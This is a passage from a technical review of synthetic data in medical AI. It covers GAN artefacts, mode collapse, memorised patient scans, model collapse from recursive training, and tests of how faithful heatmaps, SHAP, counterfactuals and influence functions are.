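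In the generated images, frames became more common on benign lesions as well as malignant ones. They were 4.4 times as common on malignant lesions as on benign ones in the real images, and 4.3 and 4.9 times as common in the generated ones. The kind of frame changed more than this ratio. Generated benign lesions had only faint frames, while malignant ones had large black frames or strong shading at the edges, so a large black frame became a perfect sign of cancer. The usual way of balancing a dataset adds to the problem. The best results came from adding 15,000 generated malignant images and no benign ones. At the rates in the table, that raises the share of malignant training images with a frame from 25% to about 35%, while the benign share stays at 6%.

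The GANs made a different error with rulers, which were somewhat more common on malignant lesions in the real images but more common on benign lesions in the generated ones.

To test whether classifiers had learned any of this, the team pasted frames, rulers and hair into the 7,530 real test images and counted how many diagnoses changed. Adding a frame changed an average of 129 diagnoses when the classifier had trained only on real images, 223 after training with the conditional GAN's images, and 59 after training with images from the separate GANs. The corresponding numbers for dense hair were 109, 439 and 122. Generated images can therefore make a classifier more or less dependent on an artefact. However, the drop to 59 came from the best of several mixtures, and the effect varied widely among the five frames tested.

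The fault barely showed in the ordinary test, where the F1 score was 92.0% with real images only, 91.5% with the separate GANs and 89.7% with the conditional one. The test photographs came from the same archive, where frames do indicate cancer, so a classifier that relies on frames scores higher. A normal test could have exposed the fault only if it used patients photographed elsewhere, where frames don't indicate cancer.

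Shahul Hameed, Qureshi and Kaushik, in *Mitigating Bias in Medical Datasets*, report that GANs reduce bias. When they used GANs to balance three small patient tables by sex and diagnosis, both accuracy and fairness scores improved. However, their test sets seem to have included generated patients. The heart disease table has 207 men and 96 women. Before balancing, every accuracy fits a test set of 61, about a fifth of those 303 patients. After balancing with most of the GANs, the accuracies mostly fit a test set of 83, about a fifth of the 414 patients in the table once generated women are added to match the number of men. The better scores may therefore reflect performance on generated patients.

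### Patients who disappear and patients who could not exist

Mode collapse, a GAN's tendency to produce only a few kinds of output, is easiest to see in a table of treatments. *Generating synthetic clinical data that capture class imbalanced distributions* (Kuo, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 8,916 people with HIV, whose treatments combined 21 drugs in 50 ways. Many patients take two basic drugs plus a third from one of two classes, such as efavirenz or nevirapine from one class, or dolutegravir from the other.

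If efavirenz is more common than nevirapine, a GAN can learn to write "efavirenz" in every record that lacks a drug from the second class. Each record is then realistic, but no record includes nevirapine. Kuo and colleagues warn that patients from under-represented backgrounds can disappear from synthetic data in the same way.

A simple audit for this is category coverage, the share of categories in the real table that also appear in the generated one. Kuo and colleagues also changed the generator so that it stores compressed features of real patients and starts from slightly altered versions of these instead of from pure noise. They report that this overcame the collapse. Starting from real patients could make them easier to identify, but the team estimated that risk at 0.095%, below the 9% limit that Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency use.

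Tables can also fail in the opposite way, by combining values that never occur together. Suppose every patient takes a drug from exactly one of two classes, 60% from the first and 40% from the second. A generator that gets both percentages right but assigns the two drugs independently gives 24% of its patients both drugs and 24% neither. Each column matches the real table, but almost half the patients are impossible. Kuo and colleagues penalise their generator when the correlation between two variables differs from the real one, which makes such records less likely but doesn't rule them out. To find the rest, an auditor needs to get rules from someone who knows the treatment and count the records that break them.

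Diffusion models seem less prone to collapse. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation* reports no collapse in MRI and CT scans, even with training sets of about 1,000 studies. But a generator that covers common cases well can still miss rare ones.

A test on real patients detects such a loss only if it includes enough patients with the missing form of the disease. Suppose 5% of people with a tumour have an unusual form, so that 4 of 80 ill training patients have it. Adding 7,840 generated ill patients without it cuts its share among the ill from 5% to 0.05%. If the test set has 20 ill patients, there is a 36% chance that none of them has the unusual form. If one does and the classifier misses it, sensitivity falls by five points, which could easily be chance. Impossible records are even harder to detect this way. They may make the classifier worse, but the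 test would not show why, and they may do no visible harm because no real patient matches them.

### Tumours that appear or vanish

Some developers make new training images by translating existing ones, for example from one type of MRI scan to another. Cohen, Luck and Honari showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) how this can add signs of disease to an image or remove them.

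CycleGAN, a popular method for translating one type of scan into another, can be trained without both types from the same person. Its discriminator compares translated scans with real scans of the target type. If all the real ones come from healthy people, a tumour in a translated scan reveals that it is artificial, so the generator does better by erasing the tumour. A second network must reconstruct the original scan from the translation, but the tumour can still disappear, because the generator can encode the information needed for the reconstruction in the image without showing the tumour.

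Cohen and colleagues took 1,700 simulated brain slices, half with tumours, and varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They trained three methods at each step, making 33 models, and used a classifier to count the tumours in 300 translated test slices. A faithful translation would give the same count at every step. CycleGAN's count rose with the share of target scans with tumours. A conditional GAN trained on matched pairs of scans gave steadier counts. The least biased method minimised the difference between corresponding pixels, but it failed on tumours when trained without any. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, likewise describes paired translation as more stable but not free of invented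 features.

Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to diagnose from translated scans, but they do not discourage using them as training data. Training on them is also risky, because a translated scan normally keeps the original's label. If the generator has erased the tumour, the classifier learns to label healthy tissue as a tumour. If there are many such errors, testing the classifier on real patients would probably show that it performs worse, but not why. Such a test would not help a doctor who reads a translated scan directly.

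### Copied patients

A generator can also fail by reproducing its training data. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four datasets: heart CT, knee MRI, brain MRI and chest X-rays. They then generated as many images with each model as there were in its training set.

Comparing pixels misses a copy that is slightly rotated, so the team trained a network to place altered versions of the same scan close together and different scans far apart. To set a threshold for copies, they found the most similar scan to each training scan among patients the generator had never seen, then took the 95th percentile of these similarities. They counted a generated scan as a copy if its similarity to a training scan was above that threshold.

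On average, the detection method flagged 37.2% of the training patients as memorised by the models and 68.7% of the generated scans as copies. Some of these are false alarms, since the method also flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the generator had not learned from, compared with 32.6% of those used in training. Two experts inspected 50 of the supposed X-ray copies and each confirmed 44, most with small differences such as missing vessels.

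Copying patients' scans harms privacy even if the generated images have no names. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) describes someone who knows that a certain patient once swallowed a ring. That person can search the generated images for a ring and find the rest of the patient's scan around it.

Copying also defeats the purpose of adding cases. One of the heart CT models learned from 242 scans and produced 242 more. By the team's percentages, about 222 of these were copies of only 106 patients, so a developer who believed that the dataset had doubled would have gained about 20 new scans.

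Dar and colleagues found that models copied more the longer they trained. With four times as many training X-rays, the share of patients memorised fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number memorised rose from 2,700 to 3,500. Training the generator on flipped and slightly rotated scans cut the share of memorised X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6%, but small structures such as wires tended to blur or disappear. A GAN produced almost no copies of the X-rays, and its images were nearly as good. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) also found that a diffusion model memorised brain scans and chest X-rays more than a GAN did, and more so with smaller training sets.

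The risk of copying is higher for patients with rare diseases. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, cite evidence that generators are more likely to memorise minority classes. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that generated tumours resembled training cases more than generated healthy anatomy did, probably because each tumour has an unusual shape and position.

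Auditors don't yet agree on what counts as a copy. Scardace and colleagues propose three categories: exact duplicates, in which every anatomical structure matches; near-duplicates, in which the patient is still recognisable despite local differences; and unrelated pairs, which are all the rest. To test detectors, they deliberately made a generator reproduce its training scans by repeating scans up to 15 times, training for longer and giving each scan a unique description. Three experts then labelled 8,780 pairs of real and generated brain scans. On these pairs, the team's detector beat existing ones by an average of 33 points on a score that combines the three categories, and by 46 points when the images were shifted or distorted. It has not yet shown the same advantage on other organs.

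Image quality scores can't replace a search for copied patients. In Dar and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the FID stopped improving after about 33,000 training steps while the number of memorised patients kept rising. Testing the classifier on real patients wouldn't reveal the copies either. They show real anatomy and usually have the right label, so a classifier trained on them performs much like one trained on repeated real cases. If the generator learned from patients who are also in the test set, its copies can even improve the classifier's test result.

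### Planted features: copied or forgotten

The same weakness in a generator can lead it to lose signs of disease or copy patients. Dombrowski and Kainz tested this by adding small artificial features to real chest X-rays and looking for them in the generated ones. One program detected the added feature, and another checked whether the rest of the image matched the training patient who had it. A good generator would put the feature on new patients, as it should with a rare sign of disease. If the feature appeared with its original patient, the generator had copied that patient, and if it never appeared, the generator had lost it.

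The main experiment used 38,493 training X-rays. The team planted four features in 1, 5, 10 and 20 images, respectively, and attached them either to unusual prompts (such as a rare diagnosis) or to common ones. They then generated enough images for a faithful model to show the features about 10, 50, 100 and 200 times, respectively. Each cell gives the number of images that showed the feature, with the number of copies in brackets.

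| Prompt | In 1 image | In 5 | In 10 | In 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful model (expected) | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Rare diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) | 38 (22) |
| Common diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| Unusual text report | 0 | 55 (47) | 111 (108) | 195 (180) |
| Common text report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features that appeared in only one training image never appeared in the synthetic images. With a common prompt, even a feature from 20 training images was almost always missing. With an unusual text report as the prompt, features appeared about as often as they should, but nearly always in copies of the original patient. The rare diagnosis gave the most hopeful result, with 16 of the 38 images showing the feature in a new patient, but 38 is still far below 200.

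A request for more cases of a rare disease is an unusual prompt, so copying real patients is the more likely failure. An unusual sign that appears in only one or two patients with the disease will probably be missing from the synthetic data.

In the team's simpler experiment without prompts, a larger training set stopped the copying but lost the rare feature. With 875 X-rays, the generator produced 47 copies of the planted image among 30,000 outputs. With 7,001 X-rays it produced none, although a model that matched the training data would have shown the feature about four times. Smaller networks also copied less, but mainly because they lost rare features. A real test set would reveal a missing sign only if it included several patients with that sign, and hospitals seldom have them.

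### Training on generated data again and again

The generators discussed so far learned from real patients, but generated records can also enter the training data for the next generator, whose output then trains another. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines the resulting decline in performance as model collapse. It builds up over successive generators, unlike mode collapse, which can happen in a single one.

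*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, January 2026) reports the largest medical test of this loop, with more than 800,000 synthetic data points. The researchers trained a first model on real clinical data and used it to generate new data. They then trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model only on the generated data, and repeated the procedure for four generations. Because they started from a fresh copy each time, the decline came from the data, not from accumulated training. After the first round, no real text or image of the kind being generated entered the loop.

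In the most quoted result, a model that writes chest X-ray reports trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays in every generation, but from the second generation on it learned from reports its predecessor had written. Its vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94. The share of reports that read "no acute findings" despite confirmed disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and sensitivity for critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. The model became no more likely to invent findings, so the harm came from omitting real ones.

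The 40% figure describes report writing and isn't evidence about classifiers trained with generated images. Some of the paper's other figures conflict. In one place, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%. In another, it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, while 95% of reports called the X-ray normal. One possible explanation is that the software counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as detections. The overall decline is too large to depend on the pneumothorax figures, which are unreliable.

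The team ran the same loop on generated X-rays. FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. Consolidation and pneumonia became much rarer, while common findings such as an enlarged heart did not change much in frequency. The share of men rose from 53% to 70%. In a separate test with hospital discharge summaries, two physicians had to rewrite 57% of the text from the first generation and about 88% from the third and fourth.

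Counting diagnoses can miss part of such a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ran a similar loop on small pictures of clothing, with some real pictures in each round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random disturbance had pushed other items into the bag category and made the real bags less typical. If the same happens with X-rays, the count of "pneumonia" could stay stable while typical cases gradually disappear.

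### Which countermeasures worked

He and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to generate more data, which failed. When they raised the number of synthetic reports from 5,000 to 25,000 by the fourth generation, the model predicted real reports even worse than before. With images, a fivefold increase improved the FID by only about 10%, and the excess of men remained.

Mixing in real data worked better. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Measured on real text, it rose from about 5.4 to 211.5 after four generations without real data, but only to 8.2 when a quarter of each training set was real, and to 6.2 when three quarters were. With images, the error in the age distribution hardly changed at a quarter real data, and fell from 10.3 years to 7.6 at three quarters.

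The third remedy was a filter that kept the synthetic samples closest to real data and favoured the most unusual real samples. Images made with a quarter real data plus the filter were almost as good as those made with half real data and no filter. In text, the filter raised the vocabulary of the generated reports from 43 words to 93, compared with 6,025 for the original model. Real data therefore preserved the model's ability to predict real reports but did not restore variety to the reports it generated.

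He and colleagues conclude that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises theoretical work that also finds that avoiding collapse requires a substantial share of real data in every round. The exact threshold probably varies with the model and the task.

Testing on real patients' X-rays would have caught this fault early, because the report writer's sensitivity on them collapsed. Tests on generated data would have hidden the fault, since the text model trained without real data had a nearly perfect perplexity of 1.08 on its own output.

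### One checked generation

Most developers who balance a diagnostic dataset add generated cases only once, so the generator's errors don't compound, and they keep the real cases in the training set.

He and colleagues also tested this simpler use by comparing classifiers trained on 1,000 real X-rays with classifiers that also received 4,000 generated ones. The added images improved performance slightly for some conditions and worsened it for others. Replacing real X-rays entirely was worse. Classifiers trained on 5,000 generated images instead of 5,000 real ones lost 0.13 in AUC for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. The test set had only 500 X-rays, so the figures for individual conditions are rough.

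One more careful round of generation can do better. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes a generator that learns from many images of common diseases, then creates variations of a single image of a rare disease without being retrained on it. Adding these variations to the training data improved classifiers' performance at low false-alarm rates. The images of common diseases supplied information beyond the single rare image, and skipping the retraining reduces the risk that the generator memorises that patient.

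The two situations can still merge. In the earlier example of a fully balanced training set, only 1% of the ill patients are real. If the developer shares this dataset without marking the generated cases, another team may train a new generator on it, starting a second round with far less real data than the 50% to 75% that He and colleagues recommend. Labeling the generated cases would let the second team remove them. He and colleagues ask for permanent labels of this kind in medical records and a minimum share of human-written data in retraining.

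### COVID-19 and the cost of haste

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had few lung scans of infected patients, and many researchers turned to GANs. *Leveraging GANs for data scarcity of COVID-19* (Ali, Grönlund and Shah, 2023) reviewed 43 such studies published by October 2021. More than half had trained on fewer than 1,000 images, and only three had images from more than 500 people. Three linked to their code, and one of those links was broken.

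Only one of the 43 studies had a radiologist rate the generated images. The radiologist could tell them from real X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and the images fell short of diagnostic quality. The other 42 mostly used scores such as FID and SSIM, or no scores at all. Nine generated or processed images without testing whether they helped to diagnose COVID-19, so they could not have detected that a generator was useless for diagnosis.

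A radiologist's rating would not have found every problem. Four studies used a public pneumonia collection that, according to Ali and colleagues, contains X-rays of children aged one to five, while early COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A classifier trained on X-rays from both groups could appear to diagnose COVID-19 by telling children from adults. A GAN trained on the same images would produce additional realistic X-rays of small chests with pneumonia and large chests with COVID-19.

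A test on real patients would catch this only if it included patients who didn't fit the pattern. If the test images came from the same two collections, the classifier would score well for the wrong reason. Ali and colleagues propose testing on adults with ordinary pneumonia and children with COVID-19. They also suggest generating images from lung scans taken before 2020 and investigating any COVID-19 diagnosis in those images.

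Public datasets also came to include one another's images during the pandemic. Three of the studies used several overlapping chest X-ray collections, and only one of those studies mentioned deleting duplicates, without explaining how they were found. A team could therefore train a model on one collection and test it on a differently named one that included some of the same patients.

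## Tests of explanations: do they show what a model learned from generated cases?

A classifier can pass an ordinary test even if it recognises COVID-19 by telling children from adults or treats a black frame as a sign of skin cancer. Prediction explanations are supposed to show developers what a classifier relies on, which might let them catch both faults without searching for unusual test patients. For generated training data, explanations help only if they describe the classifier correctly and a correct description reveals something about the generated cases.

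### Heatmaps, attributions and counterfactuals

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that raised the classifier's score. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images* describes how dermatology researchers use Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, to check whether a network responds to the lesion or to an artefact. The last layers of an image network divide the picture into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 squares, and record how strongly each learned detector responds in each square. Grad-CAM weights each detector by how much the disease score would rise if that detector responded more strongly. It then adds up the weighted responses in each square and sets negative totals to zero.

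Suppose a pneumonia classifier has only two detectors, one for cloudy patches with weight 0.5 and one for rib edges with weight −0.2. In a square over the lower lung they respond with 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a square over the shoulder they respond with 0 and 3, so the heat is −0.6 and the square stays dark. Software stretches the 49 squares smoothly over the X-ray, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

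SHAP is the best-known method for explaining predictions from tables of measurements. It divides a prediction among the patient's features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 10% risk. For one patient, it predicts 25% given only her low albumin, 14% given only her age, and 35% given both. Albumin adds 15 points if it comes first and 21 if it comes second, an average of 18. Age adds 4 or 10 points, an average of 7. The two shares sum to 25 points, the difference between her risk and the average patient's. To rank features for the model as a whole, developers average the size of these shares over many patients. A related method, LIME, changes one patient's values slightly many times, records how the prediction moves, and fits a simple formula to the results.

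A counterfactual shows what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. For an image, a generator draws the altered version. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes a skin lesion that a classifier calls malignant. The generator's benign version has lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. If each of these changes pushes the score towards benign, the classifier must be using both the pigment and the spots.

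### Comparing explanations across training sets

*The Explanation and Sensitivity of AI Algorithms Supplied with Synthetic Medical Data* (2025) compares LIME explanations from models trained on real, synthetic and mixed records. The data describe 768 women, about a third of them with diabetes. The team created synthetic patients with SMOTE and with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates each column's distribution and the correlations between columns. For each training set, a tool picked the best of 14 kinds of classifier.

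Accuracy was 0.799 with real data alone and 0.942 with real and SMOTE data together (the abstract gives 0.924). For the mixed data, LIME ranked body mass index first (score 0.14) and insulin second (0.08). With SMOTE data alone, accuracy was 0.832 and body mass index was again important. With copula data alone, accuracy fell to 0.669 and LIME emphasised skin thickness. The paper presents the explanations as confirming the accuracy results.

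The explanations can't show what a model learned from the generated cases. The best classifier was a different type for each training set, so a change in the explanation may come from the classifier instead of the data. LIME also explains one prediction at a time, and a few of these explanations reveal little about the whole model. The paper doesn't make clear whether all the test patients were real. If some were SMOTE cases, the jump in accuracy may be mostly due to the kind of leakage that Demircioğlu measured.

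The ranking should have raised a question, since doctors diagnose diabetes from blood glucose, and glucose was not among the top two features. Nearly half the insulin values in this public dataset are zeros that stand for missing measurements. When SMOTE interpolates between one of these zeros and a real value of 160, it can produce an insulin level of 40. A classifier could learn to treat such values as a sign that a patient is synthetic, and therefore diabetic. The paper doesn't test whether this happened, and the explanation would look the same if it had.

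*Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* reports a similar comparison on chest X-rays and brain scans. The team trained one classifier on real images and another only on GAN images, then covered parts of each real image in turn and measured how much each classifier's error grew. The resulting maps looked similar but were never identical, and on chest X-rays they differed more at 512 by 512 pixels than at 128 by 128. The team concluded that the two classifiers give importance to similar features, but they compared the maps by eye, on example images, without a measure of how similar two maps ought to be.

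Studies of patient records have compared how models trained on real and synthetic data rank features by importance. In *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, the two kinds of model shared at least eight of their ten most important features in each of three datasets, and the correlation between their full rankings ranged from 0.65 to 0.97. Rankings were less stable in *Data Synthetization and Feature Analysis*, a study of bladder cancer recurrence, where those from random forests shifted when synthetic data replaced real data, especially when the synthetic sets were small.

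*High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* provides the most useful comparison of this kind because it includes a baseline, the agreement between models trained on different splits of the same data. It compares feature rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that gives the top features the most weight, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The baseline agreement was above 0.9, while agreement between models trained on real data and models trained on synthetic data was 0.71 to 0.76. The paper calls the latter strong agreement, but it is clearly below the baseline, even with records of a million patients.

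### What a match proves about the data

*Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) gives the reasoning behind these comparisons: if a synthetic dataset represents the real one accurately, models trained on the two should have very similar explanations. That is reasonable, but similar explanations don't show that the synthetic data is accurate, because at least three of the faults that audits have found would leave the explanations almost unchanged.

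The two classifiers' explanations match best when the generator copies its training patients, because the second classifier then learns from nearly the same cases as the first. They also match when the generator reproduces a shortcut from the real data. If black frames are associated with cancer in both the real and the generated photographs, both classifiers will rely on the frames, and the match between their explanations will make this fault look like a valid finding.

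A generator can also leave out a rare form of the disease while barely changing the ranking of findings by average contribution. Suppose a finding adds 30 points to the predicted risk for the 5% of ill patients who have an unusual tumour, and nothing for anyone else. Its average contribution is 1.5 points among ill patients, but only 0.015 points among all patients in a clinic where 1% are ill, which puts it far down the ranking. A classifier that never learned the finding would have almost the same ranking, and it would miss those patients.

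In the study of the three record datasets, the synthetic version of the Queensland hospital data lost the weekly and yearly patterns of admissions, but the feature ranking didn't show this loss. The models still shared most of their top features because a model can predict one patient's outcome without learning when patients tend to arrive. A hospital planning its staffing from the synthetic data would be badly misled.

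A mismatch between feature rankings is also hard to interpret. In *Modeling of longitudinal immune profiles reveals distinct immunogenic signatures*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination among people with HIV, a classifier trained only on synthetic patients reached an AUC of 0.991 on real ones, against 0.996 for a classifier trained on real patients, but the correlation between their feature rankings was only 0.736. When two measurements rise and fall together, as creatinine and urea usually do in kidney disease, a classifier can use either one and perform equally well, so a difference in ranking is not in itself evidence of a flaw in the synthetic data.

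With very few real patients, even the feature ranking from real data is doubtful. In *Boosting the Predictive Power of Virus-Specific T-Cell Clinical Trials via Generative Models*, Chansky, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict who responds to a cell therapy for viral infections. Their main dataset had 74 infusions, and they trained a generator on 48 of these to produce 5,000 synthetic records. They computed Shapley values for classifiers trained with and without synthetic data. In the 74 real records, the feature most strongly linked to a good response had a correlation of 0.23. With about 40 features and 74 records, the largest correlation would be about that size even if none of the features mattered.

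None of the top five features in the main dataset was among the top five in either of the study's other two hospital groups, which supports this suspicion. A classifier trained on 5,000 synthetic records can give a stable feature ranking every time, but that ranking describes only those 48 records. Koul and colleagues warn about the same false sense of reliability in averages.

Explanations are more informative about a generator if developers apply them to a different model. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) explains a detector trained to tell real records from synthetic ones. Shapley values show which features led the detector to classify a particular record as synthetic, and a counterfactual shows the smallest change that would make the detector classify it as real. A third method plots the detector's average output for each value of a feature.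 If the real table has three times as many patients with very low albumin as the synthetic table, a good detector gives about a 75% chance of "real" at those values, so the plot shows that the generator has underproduced them. Where the output falls far below 50%, the generator has produced those values too often or invented them.

This procedure examines the generated data directly, and on two datasets it found problems that standard quality scores had missed. It still depends on a detector good enough to notice the problem, and a difference the detector finds may not harm a diagnostic classifier. Muller and colleagues' work on cystic fibrosis showed that even distorted records can improve classification.

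### Scrambling the model

All these comparisons assume that explanations describe the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and made the heatmap again. In another test, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels, so that it had nothing true to learn. A heatmap that hardly changes in these tests can't be describing what the network learned.

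Only two of the tested methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). One example is an X-ray of a child's hand, from a competition to estimate bone age. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels, produced virtually the same picture of the bones from a trained network and a random one. The picture looks sensible because the method picks out edges, and a radiologist would look at the edges of the bones anyway.

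*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the scrambling test with eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. A method passed if scrambling changed the heatmap at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both. Guided backpropagation had failed on the hand X-ray, which suggests that the result depends partly on the criterion and the images.

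The team also trained the same type of network twice on the same real pneumothorax X-rays and compared the heatmaps. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, the most consistent heatmap method scored 0.64 and the least consistent 0.18. Two networks trained to directly outline the pneumothorax scored 0.98.

In the GAN comparison on chest X-rays, the team expected the maps to differ somewhat because the classifier trained on GAN images performed worse. But maps from two classifiers trained on the same real images would differ too. To attribute a difference to the generated images, a developer has to train several classifiers on real data, measure how much their maps vary, and show that maps from the classifier trained on generated data differ from them by more than that.

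### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps matched expert annotations, pixel by pixel, with 1 being a perfect match. As a baseline, they used the same map for every patient, showing where the disease usually is.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
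| Best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average map, but it failed the scrambling test on both datasets. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test but was no better than the average map at finding a pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to know where the disease is should train a network to locate it.

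A heatmap can overlap a lesion perfectly and still misrepresent the evidence the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, distinguishes clinically plausible heatmaps from faithful ones, which reflect that evidence. Overlap with a lesion can come from the structure of the image or of the network. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives an example from a public collection of brain scans, where earlier researchers could predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heatmap centred on the tumour would not show whether the classifier also used those parts.

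Researchers can test which parts of an image a model uses by hiding part of the image and checking whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *Attention Without Grounding* for models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They hid each of 256 squares in turn, recorded how much the answer changed, and compared the results with the model's attention heatmap. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted squares were, if anything, a little less important than the others. MedGemma's attention also covered the radiologist's box less well than a randomly placed box far from it.

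Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Its heatmap still highlighted parts of the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran the localization tests on two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both passed, so the tests can detect a good heatmap. But to pass, a classifier's heatmaps only had to do clearly better than mismatched ones. For one classifier, the hottest point fell inside the radiologist's outline in 37.5% of cases.

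Synthetic images can help test explanations. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scored heatmaps on synthetic mammograms because the exact location of each lesion is known, so no radiologist has to draw it.

When the training data are synthetic, however, even a faithful heatmap can fail to show what a classifier learned. In Jiang and colleagues' generated photographs, for example, only the lesion is artificial, so a classifier that learned to recognise the generator's texture instead of the disease would respond to pixels inside the lesion. Its heatmap would correctly highlight the lesion, as a dermatologist would expect, but would not show that the classifier was responding to the texture.

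### What five skin classifiers relied on

Counterfactual images can show what changed as well as where. DeGrave and colleagues used them in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), a peer-reviewed audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic work, and the fifth imitated the winning entry in a public competition.

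The researchers trained ten generators, one for each combination of five classifiers and two image collections. Each generator learned to produce two versions of a photograph, one that its classifier would judge benign and one it would judge malignant, and to change only features that affected the classifier's score. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of images in shuffled pairs, without knowing which version was which, and described every difference they saw in their own words.

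The classifiers relied partly on signs dermatologists also use. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it usually raised the melanoma score. But the classifiers also responded to hair, to the texture of the surrounding skin and to a pink tint across the whole image, which probably reflects lighting or camera settings. In ordinary photographs, the second most frequent difference was darker skin around the lesion, which raised the melanoma score in all five classifiers. The effect was strongest in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin.

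DeGrave and colleagues then checked one of these findings without a generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images. One classifier scored pinker images as more benign and another scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had predicted. Editing the images directly isolates the effect of colour, whereas a generator may change several things at once. They could not do the same for most other features because there is no reliable way to add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

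A heatmap would probably have missed most of this, because a tint covers the whole image and pigment overlaps with everything else in the lesion. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies a related method to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray.

The audit is limited to differences that dermatologists can see and describe, so it would miss a pattern that only a network can detect. The counterfactuals could not separate dark skin from poor lighting. The method also needs the complete classifier, and developers of other well-known systems declined to share theirs. The audit exposed shortcuts learned from real photographs, but DeGrave and colleagues did not study classifiers trained with generated images, so whether the method can expose a generator's artefacts is still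 untested. A developer could test this by auditing two versions of a classifier, one trained with the generated cases and one without.

### From the patient's features to the training cases

An accurate explanation may identify features such as uneven pigment or an albumin of 30, but it does not show which training cases taught the classifier to respond to them. The same is true of the readable decision tree trained mostly on synthetic patients.

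Training-data attribution tries to fill this gap by estimating how much each training case contributed to a prediction. The direct method is to remove a case, retrain the classifier and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for thousands of cases is expensive, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{z}.$$

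Here $\Delta$ is how much the error on one patient increases after removing training case $z$, and $n$ is the number of training cases. The terms $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_z$ describe how the errors on the patient and on $z$ change when the classifier's parameters change, and $H$ describes how sharply the total training error curves around its minimum. If adjusting the parameters to fit $z$ also improves the prediction for the patient, $\Delta$ is positive and the case was helpful.

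One of their experiments resembles the problem of rare cases. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Only four children under 10 remained, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model made mistakes on children in the test set. Its feature weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one for being a child. For a misclassified child, the influence estimates showed that each of the four training children was at least 30 times as influential as any other training case. A developer could use influence estimates to search for generated cases that contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

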